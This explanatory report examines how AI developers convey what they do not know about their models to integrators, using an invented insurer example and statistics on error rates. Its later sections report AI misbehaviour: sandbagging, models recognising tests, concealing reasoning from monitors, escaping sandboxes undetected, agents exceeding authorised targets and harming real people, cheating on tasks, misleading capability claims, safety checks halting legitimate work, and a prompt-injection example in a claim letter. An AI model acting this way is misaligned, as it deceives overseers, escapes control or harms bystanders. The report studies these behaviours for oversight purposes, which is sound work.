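# How AI developers can tell integrators what they do not know about their models

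## Who builds on AI models, and what does deep uncertainty mean?

An AI model is a computer program that acquires its abilities by training on large amounts of data. Few organisations can afford the computing power, data and specialist staff needed to train a capable one, so most companies that want an AI product start from a model that somebody else trained. A developer is an organisation that trains a model and releases it to others. An integrator is an organisation that builds the model into a product or puts that product to use (known in law as a downstream provider or a deployer).

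Integrators depend on the developer for information, and that information has gaps. The developer can report how its model performed on its own tests, but on the day of release, often nobody knows how the model will perform inside a product the developer has never seen. The developer then has to explain what it does not know in terms an integrator can act on. Climate scientists and drug regulators faced the same problem long before AI developers did.

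### From developer to end user

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) starts from 36 large model providers and uses public documents dated from November 2022 to October 2026 to find links among about 9,700 organisations. Chip makers and cloud companies are far upstream, meaning that they supply things the others need. Model developers come next, and downstream of them are application builders, business customers and consumers. The supply chain is more a network than a line, because one organisation can hold several places in it. OpenAI, for example, does research, supplies models to others and runs its own chatbot. The map probably misses many small integrators, because private deals leave no public trace and coverage is thickest around the big providers.

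From here on, we use an invented example of a short part of such a chain. An insurer receives 20,000 claim letters a month. Its software team, the integrator, wants a language model to read the letters and extract the amounts to pay. The end users are the claims handlers who approve the payments. The policyholders never use the model, but it can affect whether they get their money.

The developer knows how it trained the model, holds the results of its internal tests, and can try the model on any material it can think of and obtain. It has no access to the insurer's letters, the software that scans them, or the instructions that the software team wrote for the model, all of which the team knows. The team usually reaches the model through a programming interface, so it can send in letters and count the mistakes, but it cannot inspect the training data or find out why a mistake occurred. A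 claims handler sees one letter and one amount on the screen. She can catch an error by reading the letter herself, but she cannot tell whether it is isolated or one of many like it.

That division is typical. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each party can generally see and control only the components it manages. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, which lets an integrator examine the model's internals. But the systems around the model can remain opaque, and the developer still learns nothing about the integrator's product. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of who holds a stake in AI supply chains, says users often have little view of what happens upstream, but large business customers can exert real influence on model providers. A large insurer might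 get answers that a small one would not.

No one can work out a product's behaviour by examining each of its parts separately. Neumann and Singh sketch a mental health chatbot that a company offers to its staff. An employee types that she is feeling overwhelmed. A database adds her recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate AI service classifies the result as a crisis, and a language model writes a response to the crisis, so her remark about a stressful day ends up as a formal report. Tests of the language model alone would not have revealed the problem, because the model responded reasonably to the input it received. The insurer could have a more mundane version of this problem if a scanner drops decimal points or an instruction says to extract "the total" from letters that contain two totals.

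### Model cards and system cards

Much of what developers tell integrators is in writing. One form is the model card, a short structured document on a model's uses, tests and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed the idea in response to a series of failures that were discovered only after models were in use. For instance, commercial face recognition systems had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT. She and a colleague later showed that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women.

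Mitchell and colleagues' remedy was a record of one or two pages to accompany each released model. Its nine sections run from basic details and intended use, through test data and results, to "Caveats and Recommendations". They wanted developers to break results down by group and by condition, give confidence intervals where possible, and name the uses for which the model is unsuitable, as warning labels on food and toys do. The record for a text model might warn against use on very short texts. Such statements are caveats, meaning that they limit a claim about the model or warn against a use.

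The 2019 model card proposal already included ways to report what developers do not know. Developers should try to identify who might be harmed, how likely the harm is and how large. Where they cannot, they should record that they considered the harms and that these "remain unknown". The card's last section should mention any relevant group missing from the test data. The proposal's sample card, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, discloses that the evaluation did not cover race or skin type. The proposal also acknowledges that a card's quality depends on the integrity of whoever writes it.

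Unlike a smile detector, which does one job and has right answers that people can mostly agree on, a model that generates text has no single job or agreed set of right answers. In *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 developers who document generative models on open platforms, and found them unsure what they could measure, how to evaluate it, and which party in the chain should document it. Earlier studies had mostly blamed poor documentation on a lack of time or incentive, which assumes that somebody has the information. The 17 interviews are good evidence that developers may not have it, but they cannot establish how common this is. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) draws on earlier surveys to argue that model cards focus on a model's design, training data and intended use, and are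 weak on its limitations and how the developer tested it. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), a study of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, found that people who reuse models make up for this by running their own tests, asking other users or giving up on the model.

A system card is a longer document that leading developers publish with a new model, covering tests, risks and safeguards. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) analysed 37 proposed documentation schemes and 22 papers with evidence on how such schemes work in practice. It reports proposals to document the whole system as well as the model, because real products combine models with safety filters, outside software and user interfaces, and a component may behave differently when combined with the others. This documentation would describe the system's purpose, inputs and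 outputs, and include a diagram of how the parts interact.

The name "system card" can mislead an integrator, because the system it describes is the developer's model with its safeguards. Only the insurer's software team can describe the system that will handle the claim letters, which combines a scanner, instructions, the model and payment software. Length is another obstacle. Winecoff and Bogen point out that the technical reports on the models Llama 2 and GPT-4 can exceed 50 dense pages, which suits researchers better than readers without technical training.

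### What a developer may not know

Suppose the software team asks the developer how often the model will get an amount wrong. The developer could be ignorant in four ways, and each needs a different kind of answer.

The developer may not know the exact value of a rate it has measured. Suppose it tested the model on 1,000 letters and found 20 wrong amounts. The measured rate is 2%, but another 1,000 letters of the same kind would have given a slightly different count. A standard 95% confidence interval, which allows for this variation, runs from about 1.3% to 3.1%. For 20,000 letters a month, that is about 260 to 620 wrong amounts, with 400 as the best single estimate. Testing more letters would narrow the range.

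The probability of an event may be unknown. For example, the next version of the model might start to confuse pounds with euros. This is a single event, so the 1,000 letters contain no frequency from which to calculate its probability. An engineer who knows the model might put the chance at one in ten, but the software team should know that this is a judgement.

The developer may also be unsure how good its evidence is. Perhaps the 1,000 test letters were all typed, while a third of the insurer's are handwritten. The interval from 1.3% to 3.1% doesn't account for that difference. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about counts of migrants: statisticians can put an interval around sampling error, but the error from an unrepresentative sample or inaccurate answers is harder to quantify and may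 be larger. The paper calls uncertainty about the number itself direct, and uncertainty about the quality of the knowledge behind it indirect. Indirect uncertainty is usually communicated as a list of caveats, sometimes summarized as a grade.

Finally, the developer may not know which outcomes are possible. It counted wrong amounts because it had thought to look for them, but the model may have another failure mode, a recurring way of going wrong, that is on nobody's list. Van der Bles and colleagues compare this to a crime whose perpetrator is not among the suspects. An honest assessor includes "none of the above" among the possibilities, but will find it hard to give it a probability. The developer can truthfully write only that its list is incomplete, and perhaps where it looked least.

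### Likelihood and confidence

Two of these gaps are easy to run together, because everyday speech uses words like "sure" for both. Likelihood is the probability that something happens or is true. Confidence is how well the evidence supports a statement, and that statement may itself be about a likelihood. The developer might write either of these to the software team:

- "The model gets the amount wrong in about 2 letters in 100, as we found on 1,000 of your own letters."
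- "The model gets the amount wrong in about 2 letters in 100, which is our guess from tests on printed invoices."

The measured figure and the guess give the same likelihood, but the measured figure deserves more confidence. The team could use the measured figure to start planning how many people it needs to correct errors, but if it had only the guess, it would do better to run a trial.

Van der Bles and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin that someone has flipped and covered. The probability of heads is about one half (a coin that starts heads-up lands that way about 51% of the time). But if the person who supplied the coin may be a trickster, the coin could have two heads. Refining the estimate doesn't address that possibility, which calls its whole basis into question. Such doubts affect decisions. The economist Frank Knight observed in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921)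 that a businessman's actions depend as much on his confidence in an opinion as on how favourable the opinion is. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, grades likelihood and confidence on separate scales.

The word "confidence" can mislead in two ways. A "confidence interval" describes the measured rate, and a narrow one can rest on poor evidence. In machine learning, "confidence" often means a score that a model attaches to its own answer, such as an 85% chance that a given patient will develop diabetes. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020) reviews methods for producing and displaying such scores, which is a related but separate subject. The insurer's model might attach a score of 97% to the amount it read in one letter. The developer should tell the integrator whether the model's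 answers marked 97% are right 97 times in 100, and whether anyone has checked this on handwriting.

### From risk to deep uncertainty

Knight is best known for proposing to keep the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. People can measure it when there is a group of similar cases to count. A champagne maker loses bottles that burst in production, but the share that bursts is known and nearly constant, so the loss is a cost that goes into the price. Fire insurance works the same way across many owners, although nobody can tell which building will burn. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory has no such group. His situation is nearly unique, so Knight considered it meaningless to speak of calculating the probability that the manufacturer's judgement is wrong. He added that real cases lie between these extremes.

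The claim letters also fall between the two, and their position can change. If the insurer's letters resemble the ones in the developer's test, wrong amounts are a risk like burst bottles, and the insurer can budget for about 400 a month. If the letters are handwritten, which nobody has tested, the software team is closer to the manufacturer's position. The team can move back towards risk by checking a few thousand handwritten letters by hand. But a new version of the model makes that count unreliable, because a different model made the errors.

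Later researchers on long-term policy, among them Warren Walker and Robert Lempert of the American research institute RAND, used the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which more than the probabilities is unknown. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* applies the term where experts or the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of how the situation works, the probabilities to put into it, or the value to place on the possible outcomes. The DMDU Society, a professional association for this field, includes in its definition not knowing which consequences to consider, so the definition covers failure modes that nobody has listed.

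All of this can arise with the handwritten letters. The developer and the software team may have no agreed explanation of how accuracy on printed invoices carries over to handwriting. Without one, any probability they give for next month's error rate is hard to defend. They may also disagree about what counts as a bad result, which more testing by the developer cannot settle. The insurer's finance department might regard a £500 overpayment and a £500 underpayment as equal and opposite mistakes, while a policyholder waiting for money to repair a roof would not.

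## What do developers not know about their own models?

More testing can answer only some of the software team's questions. A developer's ignorance about its own model has six main sources. Chance in the choice of test cases is the easiest to measure. Three others are tests that do not measure the job, tests that fail to bring out the model's full ability, and models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Differences between the developer's set-up and the integrator's are harder to measure, because the developer never sees the integrator's set-up. The hardest to measure are failures that nobody has thought of.

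### Sampling error

Suppose the developer tests the model on n letters and it gets a share p of them wrong. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured share and the true one, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If each letter scores 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, a single score has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the error rate. Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result. With 20 errors in 1,000 letters, the standard error is 0.44 percentage points, and two standard errors either side of 2% give a range from 1.1% to 2.9%. Wilson's method, a refinement that works better when errors are rare, gives the interval of 1.3% to 3.1% that the software team already has. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n, the developer has to test four times as many letters to halve it.

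The formula fails when the model makes no errors in the test. With p = 0 the standard error is zero, even though a short run of letters without errors doesn't prove that the model never errs. Statisticians use the rule of three instead: after n tests without an error, the true error rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A model with true error rate p gets through n letters without a mistake with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

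A developer that finds no error in 600 test letters cannot rule out an error rate of about 0.5%. At 20,000 letters a month, that would mean 100 wrong letters. This is an upper bound, and the true rate could be far lower. Whether the insurer can accept that many wrong letters depends on what the errors cost.

Rare and expensive errors are the hardest to catch this way. Suppose the model adds two zeros to the payment on one letter in 20,000, so the insurer gets about one such error a month. A test on 600 letters has a 3% chance of containing one. The developer would need about 60,000 letters, three months of the insurer's post, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Somebody would also have to know the right answer for each letter.

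Both formulas assume that the letters are a random sample and that their errors are independent, but real letters come in clusters. If the 600 letters came from 60 repair firms, ten from each on the same template, and the model either can or cannot read a given template, the developer has in effect tested only 60 templates. The rule of three then gives a ceiling of 5%, or 1,000 letters a month. More testing reduces sampling error only if the new letters differ from those already tested.

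### Tests that do not measure the job

If the developer tests 10,000 typed letters instead of 1,000, the standard error shrinks to about 0.14 percentage points, but the developer still does not know how well the model reads handwriting. Even with a suitable set of letters, a developer can test for the wrong thing. It may have checked that the model finds the repair bill, when the insurer needs the amount it owes, which is the bill minus the first £250 that the policyholder pays.

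A person who succeeds at a hard task will probably succeed at an easier one of the same kind, but this inference is less reliable for AI models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the performance of leading systems "jagged" because they answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science, yet struggle to count the objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in a long piece of work. The insurer therefore can't infer much from a high mathematics score about how a model will handle letters that contain two totals.

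METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried to express ability in a unit anyone can understand, human working time. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

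The estimates became less precise as the models improved. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explained that METR needs plenty of failed tasks to locate the point at which a model fails half the time, and Opus 4.6 failed few of the tasks in the older set. That set also had fewer long tasks than short ones, and for most of the long ones, METR had guessed how long a human would take instead of measuring it.

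METR can write longer tasks, as it did for the November 2026 results, but each generation of tasks costs more than the last. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates the cost of 50 new 32-hour tasks. Two human attempts at each task would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks.

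When data are thin, the choice of statistical method matters more. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the organisation describes correcting a mistake in its own analysis. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. A later reanalysis, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, looked at the human times, which METR had treated as exact:

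- Counting the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.
- A systematic error in the human times, as large as the ordinary differences between one person and another, moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
- The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

If the factor of 2.3 also applied to the newest figure, the true value could be anywhere from about 12 to about 62 hours, rather than 27. The rate of improvement is thus better established than the level, but an integrator deciding whether to use a particular model needs to know its level. The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the models hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore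 much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Even a perfectly measured time horizon would not show developers how far it applies to other work. METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check, and developers train their models heavily on such problems. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in *MIT Technology Review*. Within a year, though, the newest models had moved from clearly below METR's bar for evaluation design to borderline above it. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same summary says OpenAI found that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original, easier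 set.

Naam (2026) tried to estimate that gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At an 80% success rate, the horizon implied by benchmarks was 33 times the one OpenAI measured on its internal work and 41 times Google's. Naam got the benchmark figure by converting scores on a different index into METR's units, which may account for some of the gap. The ratios are too rough to use as a correction, but their direction agrees with OpenAI's own account.

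Access to a company's internal evidence does not necessarily settle such questions either. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed the evaluators confidential evidence on how much AI speeds up its research. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained significantly uncertain.

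A different kind of test, which the integrator is often better placed than the developer to run, can remove this sort of ignorance, but more tests of the same kind will not.

### Scores that understate the model's ability

Suppose the developer tells the model to "find the amount to pay" and measures an error rate of 2%. An engineer then adds an instruction to copy out the relevant line of the letter before answering, and the rate falls to 1%. The model is the same, but the first test understated what it could do. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best possible performance through prompts, tools or further training. Nobody knows when that effort is complete, so a score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

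A model's score also depends on how much computing power the evaluator uses. Bengio and colleagues report large gains on complex problems when developers let a model generate more intermediate steps before it answers, so an evaluator with more money might have recorded a better score.

For the claim letters, a lower bound is mostly good news, since the software team may be able to improve on the developer's figure. But it doesn't help anyone who needs to know that a model cannot do something. If a developer reports that its model failed to plan a cyberattack, the reader needs an upper bound on the model's ability, and a failed attempt provides one only if the testers tried as hard and as skillfully as an attacker would.

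A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the UK government, found that models can sometimes do this when told to. It had no evidence then of models doing so unprompted, according to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS. That finding is about a year old and covers the models available then.

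METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR, an outside evaluator, checked OpenAI's GPT-5 for sandbagging, or strategic underperformance. METR had an AI system review GPT-5's written reasoning from the tasks. The review helped METR conclude that sandbagging was unlikely, and it also found many cases of cheating on the tasks. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about the test conditions, which raised METR's confidence that the results were not misleading. The conclusion therefore depended partly on OpenAI answering accurately and partly on GPT-5 writing down what it was doing.

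Further elicitation can raise the lower bound on a model's capabilities, but developers cannot use it to show that they have found the model's limit, because another prompt might always do better.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

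OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026), which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, records more signs than before that the model detected that it was being evaluated. AIAIAI.FYI's news summary *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (December 2026) explains that a model that detects a test may give the answers evaluators expect. A model can detect a test from unrealistic data or inconsistent responses from simulated tools.

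Written reasoning used to offer a partial check, because a model that suspected it was being tested often wrote that down. In December 2026 AISI reported that this check is getting weaker. AISI studies monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make monitoring possible in AISI's tests of unreleased models. They found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

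*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. When researchers told recent models to leave a specified topic out of their written reasoning, they did so better than earlier models, but still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use.

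In another experiment, the researchers told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a model can reach. A monitor watched the models' actions but did not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model from a company that AISI did not name did so in 32%.

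The 45% excludes runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to take part, which were 64% of the total. Across all its runs, undetected escapes come to about 16%. AISI was testing a pre-release version with the safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly every case in which escape required the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

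This evidence does not establish that a model reads amounts more carefully when it detects a possible test. It comes from safety tests and from agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own with tools. It matters most to an integrator that lets the model act, such as by making payments without a claims handler's approval. If a model can do 40 minutes of mathematics without writing anything down, a developer that finds nothing suspicious in the written reasoning has also learned less than it would have a year or two ago.

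Repeating the same tests would measure more precisely how the model behaves under test. To learn how it behaves otherwise, the developer has to make the tests harder to recognise or monitor the model in real use. OpenAI monitors its models during internal use, as AIAIAI.FYI notes, but its employees do not use them for some of the work integrators do, such as processing insurance claims. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended.

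### Differences between the tested set-up and the integrator's

A test result applies to a model with the instructions, tools and safeguards the developer used in the test, and an integrator may change all of them. A test of election information before the US midterms in November 2026 showed how hard it can be to say which set-up a result describes.

*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, describes a test of seven chatbots. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked them practical questions about how to vote. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer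 interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface that ordinary users see.

The comparable results make it unlikely that missing safeguards explain most of Claude's errors, although they may have contributed. Even if the safeguards made little difference, Anthropic's reply is informative for integrators, because companies build products on Claude through the developer interface. By Anthropic's account, companies that use it may not get the consumer product's safeguards, and Anthropic itself said only that these "may" have been inactive.

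Other developers also add features to their products that the model alone lacks. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* announced live vote counts from the Associated Press and voting information from the organisation Democracy Works, and it describes how ChatGPT searches the web to support its answers with links. A company that built a voting assistant on an OpenAI model would need to check which of these features it was getting. Without them, the assistant might rely on what the model learned in training, which could predate a change of polling place.

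A scanner that drops decimal points, or an instruction to extract "the total", would already make the insurer's set-up differ from the developer's. A safeguard such as a filter against violent content could add another difference, because it might block a letter that describes an assault and leave the claim unread. If the software team fine-tunes the model by training it further on 5,000 old letters, its weights change, and the developer's 2% applies to a model the insurer no longer uses.

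The developer cannot test every combination. Ten sets of instructions, five sets of tools, three safeguard settings and four fine-tuned versions make 600 set-ups. Testing each on 600 letters would take 360,000 runs, and the developer would first have to guess which instructions its customers were going to write. The integrator has only one or a few set-ups to test, so it can fill this gap in knowledge by testing them and repeating the tests whenever something changes. The developer can help by describing its own set-up exactly, so that the integrator can see where the two differ.

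### Failures nobody has thought of

In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people during one of its tests of hacking skill. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI had given the agents internet access, to match the tools of a real attacker, and that in a small number of runs the agents used it to go beyond their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened control of internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran, and reconsidered their design. Several other organisations also had incidents in which agents acted in unintended ways during evaluations.

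AISI looks for dangerous behaviour professionally, but its test was designed to score hacking skill, and that kind of score does not include harm to bystanders. Once people know about such a failure, they can count it and measure the risk as they do others.

Statistics can help a little even before that. If claims handlers read 600 of the model's outputs in full and see nothing odd, the rule of three puts a ceiling of about 0.5% on the rate of any failure that a handler would recognise on sight, whether or not anyone had listed it beforehand. A method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during and after the Second World War can estimate how incomplete a list of known failures is. The chance that the next error has a new cause is roughly the number of causes seen exactly once, divided by the total number of errors found so far. If the handlers have collected 40 wrong amounts, and six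 of the causes have appeared only once, that chance is roughly 6 in 40, or 15%.

Both calculations are right only if next month's letters resemble last month's and somebody notices the error. Some failures can't be seen in any single case. When a letter gives a range of repair costs, the model might choose the low end if the writer's English is poor and the middle if it is good. Each amount would look reasonable to the handler who approved it. Someone would see the pattern only by sorting thousands of letters by the quality of their English, which nobody would do unless they already suspected it.

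## What do developers tell integrators today?

A developer can record what it tested and what precautions it took, but it cannot warn of a failure that nobody has thought of. OpenAI and Anthropic together published at least five system cards between July and November 2026. Much of the text covers dangerous abilities, misuse and models that overstep their instructions, so the insurer's software team would have to work out which parts are relevant to claim letters. The team would also need to know what the developers mean by "cannot rule out", "low risk" and "0%".

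### Classifying a model as a precaution

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI sorts models by how much serious harm they could enable and applies stronger safeguards to those that reach the High or Critical threshold in an area such as cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that in February 2026 OpenAI had no definitive evidence that its new coding model had reached High in cybersecurity, but applied the safeguards because it could not "rule out the possibility".

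In practice, that wording means OpenAI treats the model as if it had the ability. This rule makes sense when test scores are only lower bounds on what a model can do, and it lets a developer act without agreeing on a probability. But integrators can learn almost nothing from the phrase about how likely the model is to have the ability, because a developer could write it after putting the chance at 5% or at 60%.

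The later cards use firmer language. In the card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" three models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, which leaves open whether it had found the ability or assumed it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, states that Astra "meets" the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. By November, OpenAI had "determined" that both GPT-6.2 models meet that threshold too, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Readers can infer that OpenAI's doubt shrank, but largely from the change in verbs between cards.

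None of this helps the software team estimate how often a model will misread an amount. But the safeguards that come with a classification can affect the team's product. OpenAI warns in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that extra safety checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work. Users of ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, may be asked to review the action before continuing. In the programming interface, which the insurer would use, the task stops.

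The team can act on that warning without knowing how often letters will be stopped. It can count the stopped letters and send each one to a claims handler. A claim for losses from a computer break-in, with a technical report attached, might set off a check. If the team had not read the warning, it might have built software that skips stopped letters, and a policyholder would wait for a payment that nobody was processing.

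### What "low risk" refers to

Anthropic's documents contain several similar phrases with different meanings. In June 2026 it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic described Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception or cooperation with misuse, as "low" and similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. Here "low" summarises the model's behaviour in automated tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes Fable 5 as having "very low alignment risk", which is a judgement about possible harm. A model could misbehave fairly often in tests and still pose little risk of catastrophe if it is not capable enough to cause one.

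The Opus 5 card adds that the new model has "no new concerning alignment properties". The value of this comparison depends on what Anthropic knew about the older models and where it looked for differences. It can still help an integrator who has used one of those models. If the software team had run Opus 4.8 on its letters for six months, "similar to Opus 4.8" would refer to behavior it had seen for itself. But the similarity is in alignment tests, so the team would still have to check whether the new model reads amounts as well as the old one.

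Anthropic presented Fable 5's alignment as an inference rather than a separate measurement. It expected Fable 5 to be similar to Mythos 5 because the underlying model is the same. Since Anthropic gave this reason, readers can judge how far the inference goes. The inference is strong for tendencies that training produced and weaker for anything the safeguards change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, explains that Fable's additional safeguards prevent it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so integrators can't assume that the two versions refuse the same requests.

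Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", but noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so readers should not make much of the change.

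METR reviewed that rating in October 2026, in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

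METR and Anthropic thus agreed on the likelihood but disagreed about how much confidence the evidence deserves. How long a low rating lasts also depends on the reason for it. The rating may still apply to the model's successor if training has made the model trustworthy, but it won't apply to a stronger model if this one is merely too weak to do much harm. A reader who saw only the word "low" would not know whether to expect the rating to last.

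Reviews of this kind can also follow a document as it changes. METR (2026) had earlier reviewed the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February report. It published its original review and an updated version that covered changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. An ordinary integrator lacks METR's time and access to unpublished evidence, but it can read the review, and it would learn more from METR's reasons than from the rating.

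### Figures and their qualifications

The GPT-6 Astra card gives 95% confidence intervals for how often the model refused a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safety training. To check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that was not used to produce the training data. The intervals do not account for how these prompts differ from the ones real attackers will write.

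For several other tests, OpenAI states what the figures do not measure. One set uses conversations based on real examples that OpenAI chose because its existing models were not yet handling them well. OpenAI warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic" and gives a similar warning about its tests for users under 18. It ran the conversation tests without the safeguards that surround the model in its own products. An integrator can use the results to compare two models on hard cases, but should not multiply the error rates by its number of users to predict how many failures it will get.

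Prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in the material it reads, matters more to the insurer. A claimant might write in small print that the amount to pay is £9,000. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks and its predecessor resisted 96.23%, so the success rate fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480. If ten letters a month contained attacks like OpenAI's, the insurer could expect one to succeed about every four years.

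That figure is an average over single attempts. If a fraudster sent 500 different versions, and each had an independent chance of 0.21%, the chance that at least one would work is

1 − 0.9979⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 65%

Real attempts would not be independent, and a fraudster might be better or worse at this than OpenAI's attacking model. For jailbreaks, OpenAI also reports a worst case, in which the model passes only if it withstands all n attempts. A result in that form would help the insurer more, because one successful letter can cost it money and the fraudster can keep trying.

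The launch post gives OpenAI's results on alignment as single percentages. All the tests below are OpenAI's own, and lower is better.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned outcomes when operating a computer | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| The same, with an automatic reviewer checking actions | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| Trying to get round the reviewer's refusal | 0.29% | 0.00% |
| Going beyond the authorised target in a hacking task | 48.2% | 0.0% |
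| Misleading claims about its own capabilities | 12.2% | 4.2% |

The top two rows are unusually helpful to an integrator because they show the model with and without one of its safeguards. The reviewer cut Sol's rate to about a fifth. In the test without the reviewer, OpenAI used generic tools and left out protections that Codex and ChatGPT Work users normally get. A company that builds its own agent on the API may have a setup closer to the one in the top row. But the rates will not carry over to that company's agent, because OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that provoke misbehaviour.

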